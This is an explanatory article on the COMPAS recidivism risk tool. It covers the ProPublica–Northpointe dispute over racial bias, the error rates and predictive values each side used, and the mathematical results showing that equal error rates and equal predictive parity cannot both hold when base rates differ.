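# False positives and false negatives in criminal risk assessment: the COMPAS dispute and the costs of error

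## Risk scores, cut-offs and the two kinds of error

Criminal risk assessment means estimating how likely a person is to be arrested again, miss a court date or commit a violent crime. Judges, jail staff and probation officers in the United States use these estimates when deciding whom to hold before trial and how closely to supervise people in the community. Any such method will be wrong about some people, either because they were rated dangerous and stayed out of trouble or because they were rated safe and were soon arrested again.

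The best-known argument about these errors concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, examined the same records and rejected the claim of bias. Much of the disagreement came from which errors each side counted and what it divided them by.

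### What COMPAS is and what goes into it

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, first developed COMPAS in 1998. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes a web-based instrument that assesses both risk and "needs", meaning problems such as drug use or unstable housing that a treatment plan might address. Agencies choose which scales to use. Pretrial staff might run only the scales for failure to appear in court, while a probation department might sort its caseload with the recidivism and violence scales and give the full assessment only to people who score medium or high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods article behind its investigation, reports that Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial.

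Most of the roughly 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire are not used to calculate a person's risk of reoffending, although many accounts say that all of them are. In January 2018, an article in the journal Science Advances described the risk model as using 137 inputs. The company, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items measure needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only".

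The 2012 guide lists 25 items for the general recidivism scale. The two counts probably differ because one input can combine several questions. The violence scale combines questions in this way. The guide lists 28 items for it, while *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) lists five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, and three smaller scales covering history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education. Race is not an input, as Robert Long (2020) notes in *Fairness in machine learning*. Northpointe has published the variables in each scale but kept their weights secret, so outsiders can only partly check how the scores are calculated.

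Current users of COMPAS are hard to identify. Severson's draft report from January 2026 documents one, a county jail in New Mexico. Staff there run COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to set each person's custody level, and the outcome of interest is misconduct inside the jail rather than re-arrest. Severson also writes that hundreds of jurisdictions nationwide use COMPAS, but cites publications from 2009 and 2019. The federal Office of Justice Programs lists COMPAS as a statewide tool for prisons, probation and parole in Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming, and for probation in New York. The list is undated and has no data for Florida, so it does not show whether Broward County still uses the tool.

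### From raw score to label

For each scale, the software first computes a raw score. Raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87 in a reference sample of 7,381 offenders. To make these scores easier to interpret, Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a "norm group" of offenders from lowest to highest and divided the ranking into ten equal parts, or deciles. A new person's risk score is the decile their raw score falls into. Someone with a 4 is rated less risky than about 60% of the norm group and riskier than about 30%.

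COMPAS labels deciles 1 to 4 Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. These boundaries divide a ranking, and nobody set them by weighing the harm of jailing a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) calls scores of 1 to 4 on the failure-to-appear scale low because they are "clearly lower than 'average'". The arithmetic doesn't require a boundary at any particular decile either. For substance abuse, the company groups all scores from 5 upwards under "highly probable".

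The meaning of a label also depends on the norm group, which the agency chooses. The 2012 guide offers eight, separated by sex and by setting (prison and parole, jail, probation, or a composite). The same answers can therefore produce different deciles in different agencies. Northpointe acknowledges in the guide that if a norm group consists of highly violent offenders, a low decile does not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

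New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) tested the recidivism scale on people on probation and found that the re-arrest rate rose steadily with the score, from 9.1% in decile 1 to 64.1% in decile 10. The table shows the DCJS results for each risk label alongside the distribution of labels in Broward County, which Barenstein (2019) counted in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

| Label | Deciles | Share of norm group | Broward defendants | Re-arrest rate, New York probation |
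|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–4 | about 40% | 3,897 (54%) | 16.9% |
| Medium | 5–7 | about 30% | 1,914 (27%) | 32.7% |
| High | 8–10 | about 30% | 1,403 (19%) | 53.8% |

Even in the High group, then, barely more than half of the New York probationers had a new arrest.

### Counting the errors

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, covering 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom staff had assessed before trial. Its reporters searched public records up to April 1, 2016 for later offences, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75%. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court, although arrest is only a stand-in for new crime. After they removed people with too short a follow-up, 7,214 defendants remained.

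Counting errors requires a yes-or-no prediction, but COMPAS gives a score instead. ProPublica therefore chose a cut-off, the score at or above which a person counts as high risk. It set the cut-off at 5, which groups Medium with High, and justified this with a remark in Northpointe's guide that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores". *Predicting Crime*, a chapter in the textbook *Elements of Data Science*, reproduces the analysis and calls the choice arbitrary. At the least, the choice was about labels, and nobody tied it to the consequences of a mistake.

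With the cut-off at 5, every defendant falls into one of four cells. "Positive" is used as in medical testing and means that the person received the high-risk label.

| | Labelled low risk (1–4) | Labelled high risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest recorded | 2,681 true negatives | 1,282 false positives | 3,963 |
| New arrest recorded | 1,216 false negatives | 2,035 true positives | 3,251 |
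| Total | 3,897 | 3,317 | 7,214 |

Four measures come out of this table, and each has a different denominator.

- The **false positive rate** is the share of recorded non-reoffenders who were labelled high risk: 1,282 ÷ 3,963, or 32%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of recorded reoffenders who were labelled low risk: 1,216 ÷ 3,251, or 37%.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of people labelled high risk who went on to a recorded new arrest: 2,035 ÷ 3,317, or 61%.
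- The **base rate** is the share of all defendants with a recorded new arrest, whatever their label: 3,251 ÷ 7,214, or 45%.

Both error rates are calculated within the rows of the table, which group people by what they later did, while predictive value is calculated within a column, which groups them by label. By convention, the false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who were labelled high risk, which here is 32%. In ordinary English, the term could also mean the same 1,282 false positives as a share of everyone labelled high risk (39%) or of all defendants (18%).

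A mistake in ProPublica's data shows that these measures have different denominators. Anyone scored after April 1, 2014 could not have had two full years of follow-up by the time the records ended. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest, but Barenstein found that it kept 998 who had one. Removing those 998 lowers the base rate from 45% to 36% and the positive predictive value from 61% to 52%. The false positive rate does not change, because it is a share of non-reoffenders, and everyone removed was a reoffender. The false negative rate falls only from 37.4% to 37.3%, because the 998 had almost the same mix of low and high labels as the other reoffenders. Northpointe used ProPublica's dataset in its reply and missed the problem too, so both sides argued from the uncorrected figures.

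The correction also lowers the share of Broward defendants labelled low risk who had a new arrest, from 31% to 24%. The uncorrected figure is close to New York's rate for Medium, and the corrected one is still well above New York's 17% for Low. The two populations differ, and local police practice may too, which is another reason not to read "Low" as a fixed probability.

### Moving the cut-off

If a court in Broward County raised the cut-off from 5 to 6, the 681 people who scored 5 would switch from high risk to low risk, and everyone else would keep the same label. Among those 681, people with no new arrest would change from false positives to true negatives, and people with a new arrest would change from true positives to false negatives. Raising the cut-off can remove false positives and add false negatives, but never the reverse. Lowering it can add false positives and remove false negatives.

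The most extreme cut-offs eliminate one kind of error but maximise the other. Labelling all 7,214 defendants high risk produces 3,963 false positives and no false negatives, while labelling none of them high risk produces 3,251 false negatives and no false positives.

A more realistic cut-off is 8, which reserves the high-risk label for people whom COMPAS itself rates High. Only 1,403 defendants keep the label. Even if all of them had a new arrest, 1,848 of the 3,251 recorded reoffenders would be labelled low-risk, so the false negative rate would be at least 57%, up from 37%. ProPublica tried this cut-off and reported lower false positive rates, 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Those two groups made up 6,150 of the 7,214 people, and the rates imply that false positives among them fell from 1,154 to roughly 360.

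Moving the cut-off on an existing score cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, but a better score could. ProPublica found that the COMPAS decile scores correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 100% for a perfect score. equivant cites 0.70 on a closely related measure as the accepted standard for such tools, and maintains that COMPAS meets it. At either level of accuracy, many people who will be arrested again score lower than many who will not, so any cut-off between the extremes labels some people high risk who will not be rearrested and some people low risk who will.

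### Score, label and decision

COMPAS produces a score and a cut-off turns it into a label, but a judge or an official still decides what to do, so a wrong label does not necessarily lead to a wrong decision. Long therefore defines false positives separately for predictions and decisions. For a decision about pretrial detention, a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have been arrested again if released.

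ProPublica's table counts errors in the risk labels. It doesn't show how many of the 1,282 false positives judges detained, or how many of the 1,216 false negatives they released. Suppose a judge detains only people who score 8 or more, a rule Long uses as an example. A defendant who scores 6 and has no new arrest would be a false positive in the table, even though the judge correctly released them.

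Officials can also depart from the tool's recommendation. At the New Mexico jail that Severson studied, staff may override the recommended custody level for any of 14 approved reasons, and did so in about 4.8% of cases. The tool can also inform decisions that do not involve custody. If a probation department uses the recidivism scale to choose whom to assess in full, a false positive may lead only to a longer interview.

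Detention is a further difficulty because it changes the outcome the score is meant to predict. A person in jail has little chance of a new arrest, whatever they would have done outside. ProPublica allowed for this by counting someone as a non-reoffender only after two years outside a correctional facility. That makes the labels easier to check, but researchers still cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if free during the weeks or months in jail.

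## What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

ProPublica opened *Machine Bias* with two arrests for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, who is black, was 18 when she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 in total. She had four juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8 on COMPAS. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Borden was a false positive and Prater a false negative. ProPublica presented them as examples of a pattern in which the tool wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants and mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants.

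Two hand-picked cases cannot establish a pattern. The evidence for it lies in the error counts for each race.

### One table, two sets of percentages

ProPublica published separate counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, again treating a score of 5 or more as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives (low risk, no new arrest) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positives (high risk, no new arrest) | 805 | 349 |
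| False negatives (low risk, new arrest) | 532 | 461 |
| True positives (high risk, new arrest) | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (45%) had been labeled high-risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who were arrested again, 532 of 1,901 black defendants (28%) and 461 of 966 white defendants (48%) had been labeled low-risk.

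Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a report by its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, who grouped the same people by risk label. Among people labelled high risk, 805 of 2,174 black defendants (37%) and 349 of 854 white defendants (41%) had no new arrest. Among people labelled low risk, 532 of 1,522 black defendants (35%) and 461 of 1,600 white defendants (29%) had a new arrest.

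| Errors counted | Divided by | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | Recorded non-reoffenders | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives | Recorded reoffenders | 28% | 48% |
| False positives | Everyone labelled high risk | 37% | 41% |
| False negatives | Everyone labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

The 805 black defendants who were flagged but did not reoffend made up 45% of all black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of all black defendants who were flagged. Neither side disputed the other's arithmetic, and ProPublica had also reported that flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates, 63% for black and 59% for white defendants. Both sides used data containing the follow-up error that Barenstein later found.

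The split comes from different base rates. In these counts, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, and COMPAS scored 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants above the cut-off. Brookings' *Are criminal risk assessment scores racist* called ProPublica's false positive rates "dangerously misleading" because a group with more re-arrests, and therefore higher average scores, will mechanically have a higher false positive rate.

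Northpointe described the gaps it found as slight and took them as evidence of predictive parity. How slight they are depends partly on the sample. Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, tested a subset of 5,278 defendants and found both gaps statistically significant. In the larger counts above, the four-point gap among flagged defendants is almost exactly at the conventional 5% significance threshold, while the six-point gap among those labelled low risk is clearly significant. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also found a significant gap in predictive value, concentrated among younger black men, whose high-risk labels were correct more often than those of white defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tracked re-arrests over time and found a racial difference among defendants labelled Low but detected none among those labelled Medium or High.

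These gaps don't support a claim that COMPAS overstated black defendants' risk, because black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label.

The violence scale produced a similar pattern, with a false positive rate of 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Of the people it flagged, 79% of black defendants and 83% of white defendants had no new arrest for a violent crime. A scale can therefore come close to predictive parity even when its label is unreliable for both groups.

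### Why each side chose its denominator

Northpointe called the false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors" and said that they were "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", because nobody knows, when scoring a defendant, whether that person will reoffend. The practitioner therefore cannot tell which defendants the error rate for non-reoffenders applies to. The practitioner does know each defendant's label, so it is more useful to know how often people with that label are arrested again.

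ProPublica answered that the results look different to defendants, especially those the tool wrongly classed as future criminals. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants were labeled high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's. Danielle Citron, a law professor, connected this to due process, which exists to protect people from false accusation.

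Northpointe's argument is sound for the decision a judge has to make, but it is weaker as an objection to auditing a tool two years later, when the outcomes are known. Predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, also can't be calculated until the follow-up is over.

ProPublica's comparison shows that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black non-reoffenders more often than white non-reoffenders, but not that it scored similar people differently. The two groups differed in the things COMPAS measures, and Hamilton found that their average scores were 4.22 for Black non-reoffenders and 2.94 for white non-reoffenders. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in risk, even though neither group had new arrests.

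ProPublica added that COMPAS flagged "too many" black defendants, since it labeled 59% high-risk and only 51% were arrested again, and too few white defendants, since it labeled 35% high-risk and 39% were arrested again. This argument depends on the cut-off. By Hamilton's figures, counting only scores of 8 or more would flag 27% of black and 11% of white defendants, far below each group's re-arrest rate.

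### Equal accuracy in ranking

Northpointe also pointed to the AUC, or area under the curve, which measures how well a score ranks people. If every recorded reoffender is paired with every recorded non-reoffender, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score, counting a tie as half. Chance gives 0.5, as with ProPublica's ranking measure. The curve plots the share of reoffenders flagged (100% minus the false negative rate) against the share of non-reoffenders flagged (the false positive rate) at each possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

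The AUC was 0.69 for both black and white defendants, which Northpointe called "accuracy equity". ProPublica's ranking measure, which accounts for the timing of arrests, was also nearly the same for the two races, at 62.3% and 62.5%.

Equal AUCs, however, are weak evidence against racial bias, because each AUC compares only defendants of the same race. If the software added a fixed penalty to every black defendant's raw score, the order among black defendants, and therefore their AUC, would stay the same, but more of them would score above any given cut-off.

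In its technical response, ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed the curves, a technique suited to continuous measurements rather than to deciles. ProPublica plotted the unsmoothed curves and reported clear differences between the races.

### Hamilton on how the measures suited their users

Hamilton, who teaches law and criminal justice at the University of Surrey, examined both the language and the statistics of the dispute. Northpointe received most of the scrutiny because it had a product to defend.

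Some of the company's positions seemed inconsistent. It dismissed the false positive and false negative rates as useless but promoted the AUC, which is calculated entirely from those rates. Its 2017 guide to COMPAS then cited similar error rates across groups in a California county as "evidence of model error fairness". Hamilton also searched the company's earlier public documents for the terms "Model Errors" and "Target Population Errors" (Northpointe's name for the errors divided by label) and did not find them. Northpointe had presented the terms as standard, but it appears to have coined them for the dispute.

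Northpointe objected that the error rates ignore the base rate and said elsewhere that they change with it, but both claims can be true. The false positive rate counts only people who did not reoffend, so its formula does not include the base rate. In a group with a higher base rate, however, those people also tend to have higher scores, which raises their false positive rate.

Researchers also disagree about which measure is standard, though popularity would not settle which one is right. Hamilton cites a survey of fairness definitions in which the two error rates had almost twice as many citations as positive predictive value. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who wrote in 2018 that most other researchers do not use unequal false positive rates to measure racial bias.

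Hamilton concludes that both sides stressed the definitions that best suited their perspectives. ProPublica's measure produced gaps of about 20 points, and Northpointe's gaps of 4 and 6. That is a reason to check what each side left out, though a self-serving choice of measure can still be defensible.

### The rejoinder by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside Northpointe, replied to ProPublica in the journal Federal Probation with *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not advocating COMPAS and did not endorse risk assessment at sentencing, but feared that a mistaken charge of bias would discredit tools that might help reduce imprisonment. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* cites their article as a refutation.

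Their main complaint was that ProPublica had ignored an established method of checking for bias. In educational and psychological testing, a test has predictive bias if the same score is associated with different outcomes in different groups. A difference in average scores does not by itself show bias, because the groups may differ in what the test predicts.

Flores and colleagues applied this standard to 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They predicted re-arrest from the COMPAS decile, age and sex, and then added race to see whether it improved the prediction. At the same decile, age and sex, black defendants had 9% higher odds of a new arrest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Re-arrest also rose with the score at about the same rate for both races. Re-arrest rates within each label were close too. Among defendants labelled Low, 35% of black and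 29% of white defendants were re-arrested. The rates were 56% and 53% for those labelled Medium, and 75% and 73% for those labelled High.

Hamilton ran a similar test on a sample of the same size but left out age and sex. In this version the racial difference was significant, with black defendants' odds of re-arrest 14% higher at the same decile. By the testing standard, this is a bias in black defendants' favour, because their scores slightly understated their recorded re-arrests. Neither version supports the idea that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores than their re-arrest rates warranted. Both versions take arrest records at face value, a limitation that Flores and colleagues acknowledge.

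The rejoinder also correctly criticized a weak piece of evidence in ProPublica's article. ProPublica had estimated that defendants labelled High were more likely to reoffend than those of the same race labelled Low, by a factor of 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for black defendants. It concluded that the score performed differently by race, although the difference had a p-value of about 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Flores and colleagues argued that the threshold should be much stricter, such as 0.001, for a sample of more than 10,000.

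Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scale on pretrial defendants, when Northpointe had developed it for people under supervision after their cases had ended. But if the scale did not suit those defendants, the problem seems to lie with Broward County, whose pretrial staff had used COMPAS since 2008. ProPublica was studying that practice.

### Counting Medium as high risk

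Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by grouping Medium scores with High ones. ProPublica cited Northpointe's user guide to defend the grouping, and replied that the disparity was "starker" when it counted only High scores. Flores and colleagues recommended calculating the results both ways, and did so on their smaller sample.

| | Medium and High flagged: black | Medium and High flagged: white | Only High flagged: black | Only High flagged: white |
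|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 75% | 73% |

Moving the cut-off from 5 to 8 shrinks the racial gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to 9, but it raises the ratio between the rates from about 1.9 to about 2.9. Northpointe was correct that ProPublica's lower cut-off produced higher false positive rates, but the racial disparity exists at both cut-offs.

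The figures also show how AUCs can be similar when error rates differ so much. Flagging only High scores flags 5% of white non-reoffenders and 20% of white reoffenders, compared with 14% and 38% for black defendants. Including Medium scores raises those shares to 22% and 50% for white defendants and 42% and 72% for black defendants. All four pairs could lie on a single smooth ROC curve. The tool ranks people about equally well within each race, but the same cut-off falls at a different point on the curve for each.

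Flores and colleagues observed that some people would prefer to flag only defendants scored High, to limit how many are flagged, while people with a low tolerance for reoffending and victimisation would also flag those scored Medium. The choice depends on how people weigh the harm of each kind of error, which cannot be determined from the data.

### "45 percent more likely"

ProPublica also made an argument that did not rest on error rates. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a Medium or High risk label, even after it adjusted for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. The figure comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome, using data on 6,172 defendants.

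The 45% figure comes from the model's published coefficients. The reference case is a white man aged 25 to 45 facing a felony charge, with no prior offences and no new arrest within two years. The constant is −1.526, so his probability of a higher-risk label is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.526), or about 18%. For an otherwise identical black defendant, adding the coefficient of 0.477 gives −1.049 and a probability of about 26%, which is 45% higher.

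ProPublica's 45% relative difference applies to that reference man. With five prior offences, the same coefficients give a white defendant about a 45% probability of a higher score and a black defendant about 57%, a relative difference of 26%. With ten, the relative difference falls to about 10%. ProPublica calculated its 77% figure for the violence scale in the same way, from probabilities of about 10% and 17%.

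Northpointe said that ProPublica had misspecified its regression and had miscalculated and misinterpreted the relative risks. Flores and colleagues thought that ProPublica had confused cause and outcome by using a later arrest to explain an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it wanted to know whether black and white defendants with similar records and similar later conduct received similar labels, and was not trying to predict reoffending. Using a later arrest to explain an earlier score is legitimate for that purpose.

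The more serious problem is what the model omits. COMPAS uses more information than ProPublica's regression did, and the regression's three age bands treat an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old alike. Whether someone had a new arrest is also a crude indicator of how risky they had been. If black and white defendants differed on omitted factors that predict re-arrest, the model would attribute part of that difference to race. *Machine Bias* said that the test "isolated the effect of race", but it could not do that. The regressions that predict new arrests from score and race are better evidence on whether black defendants' higher scores were unwarranted. Black defendants did not have fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same score, as they would have if the higher scores had been unwarranted.

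### What the data settled and what they could not

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the now usual verdict on the dispute: "Both were right." Both sides calculated their percentages correctly from the table, but not everything they wrote about those percentages was right.

ProPublica several times described its results as if it had used Northpointe's denominator, and each time it got the comparison between black and white defendants backwards. In its reply to the company, it wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23% of comparable white defendants. Among defendants labelled higher risk, the true figures are 37% and 41%. In December 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* stated that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than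 black defendants with comparably low scores. The rates in the table are 29% for white defendants and 35% for black defendants.

The technical response contains a subtler version of the mistake. ProPublica calculated a likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders given a higher score divided by the share of non-reoffenders given one, and got 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. It inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. But a likelihood ratio only measures how much a higher score multiplies a group's starting odds of reoffending. A higher score raised the odds for white defendants from 0.65 (966 reoffenders to 1,488 non-reoffenders) to 1.45, or a 59% chance, and for black defendants from 1.06 to 1.70, or a 63% chance.

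Other factual disputes were minor. Northpointe found overlapping time intervals in one of ProPublica's datasets, and ProPublica conceded the error, which affected four of 10,985 people and did not change the results.

Northpointe's central charge was that ProPublica had used the "incorrect classification statistics", as though the choice between the two denominators were a technical matter with a right answer. But the counts cannot settle whether fairness requires a high-risk label to mean the same thing for every race, or requires people who will not reoffend to face the same chance of a wrong label, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, writing in the Washington Post (2016), called this "a subtle ethical question". The testing standards that Flores and colleagues invoked do not settle it either, because a tool can pass their test for predictive bias and still leave one group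 with more of the harm. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made this point in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

By the end of 2016, four teams of researchers had shown that a score could not meet both demands when the groups of defendants being compared had different re-arrest rates. Northpointe told ProPublica it had no comment, and Broward County officials said they had not changed how they used the scores.

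## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values conflict

A group's base rate, positive predictive value and two error rates all come from the same four cells, so any three of them determine the fourth. Chouldechova gave the equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In Broward County, COMPAS's high-risk labels were about equally reliable for black and white defendants, but the two groups had different base rates, so COMPAS could not also have had equal error rates.

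### An identity from the four cells

Take a group of N people with base rate p. In that group pN people have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not. The high-risk label catches all the reoffenders except the false negatives, so the number of true positives is

TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

The positive predictive value (PPV) sets the ratio of false positives to true positives, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two false positives for every three true positives. The number of false positives is therefore

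FP = (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation does not depend on race, COMPAS or the choice of cut-off. For black defendants in ProPublica's counts, the three factors are 1,901/1,795, 805/1,369 and 1,369/1,901. Their product is 805/1,795, or 45%, which is the false positive rate ProPublica reported.

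Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in each of two groups, whose base rates are 51% and 39%, as in Broward County.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| True positives | 332 | 254 |
| False positives | 221 | 169 |
| Non-reoffenders | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

The higher base rate raises the false positive rate in two ways. The group has more true positives, and at a fixed PPV the number of false positives rises in proportion. The group also has fewer non-reoffenders, so false positives make up a larger share of that total.

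A court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 28% and keep the PPV at 60%, but only by raising the false negative rate from 35% to 60%. It could instead equalise both error rates, but the PPV would then differ between the groups. If the false positive and false negative rates were 35% in each group, 66% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 54% in the second.

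*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with hypothetical parolees. Half of the women and two-thirds of the men fail on parole, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for each sex. Predictions of failure are wrong for 40% of the women but only 25% of the men, while predictions of success are wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men. When the men's predictions are adjusted so that predictions of success are wrong equally often for both sexes, the men's false negative rate falls to 20%, while the women's remains 40%.

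Because the identity is a product, it also splits the disparity ProPublica found into factors. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies that ratio by 1.63, the lower false negative rate for black defendants by 1.38, and their slightly higher PPV by 0.85. These factors are not separate causes, since a group with more reoffenders will usually have higher scores and so a lower false negative rate at the same cut-off. Still, the gap in Broward County was larger than the base rates alone would have produced.

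The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the label never produces a false positive. In the second case, the PPV is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever its base rate. The label could still miss some reoffenders, provided it missed the same share in each group. No recidivism tool comes close to eliminating false positives.

### The same conflict in scores

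Chouldechova's identity concerns high-risk and low-risk labels. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related theorem about the scores themselves. They treat a score as a probability and consider three conditions.

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
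- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. COMPAS did not meet the second of the three conditions, since black non-reoffenders scored higher on average than white non-reoffenders.

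The proof is short. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. If a group's scores are calibrated, its average score must equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranged, this is

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The equation resembles Chouldechova's identity, with average scores in place of error rates. If reoffenders have an average score of 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.42 in a group with a base rate of 51% and 0.26 in a group with a base rate of 39%. For both averages to match across groups with different base rates, the reoffenders' average, y, has to be 1 and the non-reoffenders' average, x, has to be 0. Every reoffender then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

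The proof uses calibration only to ensure that each group's average score matches its base rate. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) therefore note in *Beyond Incompatibility* that the conflict remains under this weaker condition, even if individual scores are badly calibrated.

The exception for equal base rates is limited. Kleinberg and colleagues show that some score will then meet all three conditions, but their example gives everyone the same number, so it can't tell people apart. A more informative score might still fail one of the conditions.

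Kleinberg and colleagues require calibration at every score, while Chouldechova requires only that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions compare average scores, which can be equal across groups even when error rates differ at a particular cut-off. Neither result is a special case of the other, although Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers high and low labels, if each label is treated as a score equal to the reoffending rate of the people who receive it. Calibration then requires that people labelled high reoffend at the same rate in each group, and that people labelled low do too.

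Researchers found this problem long before COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to the 1960s and 1970s, when specialists in educational and employment testing proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that these definitions could not all hold at once.

### Why calibration does not guarantee predictive parity

Calibration compares people with the same score, but a high-risk label covers people with many different scores. Two groups can have identical reoffending rates at every score and still differ in PPV if a larger share of one group's flagged members score near the top of the scale. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes some confusion in the research literature over this point.

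The COMPAS figures show the effect. In the sample that Flores and colleagues analysed, about 46% of the black defendants who scored 5 or more were rated High rather than Medium, compared with about 32% of the white defendants. If 55% of people rated Medium and 74% of those rated High had a new arrest, regardless of race, the PPV would still be 64% for black defendants and 61% for white defendants. The actual figures were 65% and 59%, so the different mix of scores accounts for part of the gap.

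Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, worked out how to restore exact parity after a cut-off. They look for the most accurate rule under which each label has the same reoffending rate in both groups. On the COMPAS data, they first replaced each decile with the re-arrest rate of everyone who received it. The best rule for black defendants flags everyone who scores 5 or more. For white defendants, no simple cut-off meets the requirement, so the rule has to assign some labels at random, and the nearest simple cut-off is 6.

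Making the predictive values exactly equal would make the error rates more unequal. In ProPublica's counts, 63% of flagged black defendants and 35% of unflagged black defendants had a new arrest. For both figures to hold among white defendants, 39% of whom had a new arrest, a court could flag only 16% of them instead of 35%. Their false positive rate would fall from 23% to about 10%, and their false negative rate would rise from 48% to about 75%. Black defendants' rates would stay at 45% and 28%.

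Benger and Ligett also show how to find the rule with the smallest difference in error rates among those that keep exact parity. Such a rule may not exist when there are many groups, because every group must be able to reach the same pair of reoffending rates.

### Human judges and the choice of measure

Replacing COMPAS with judges' own assessments would not avoid the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem holds however the scores are produced, and Chouldechova's identity applies to any yes-or-no prediction. If a judge's predictions are equally reliable for two groups with different base rates, and some of the people the judge expects to reoffend do not, the judge's error rates must differ between the groups. These error rates are harder to see because judges rarely record a prediction for each defendant.

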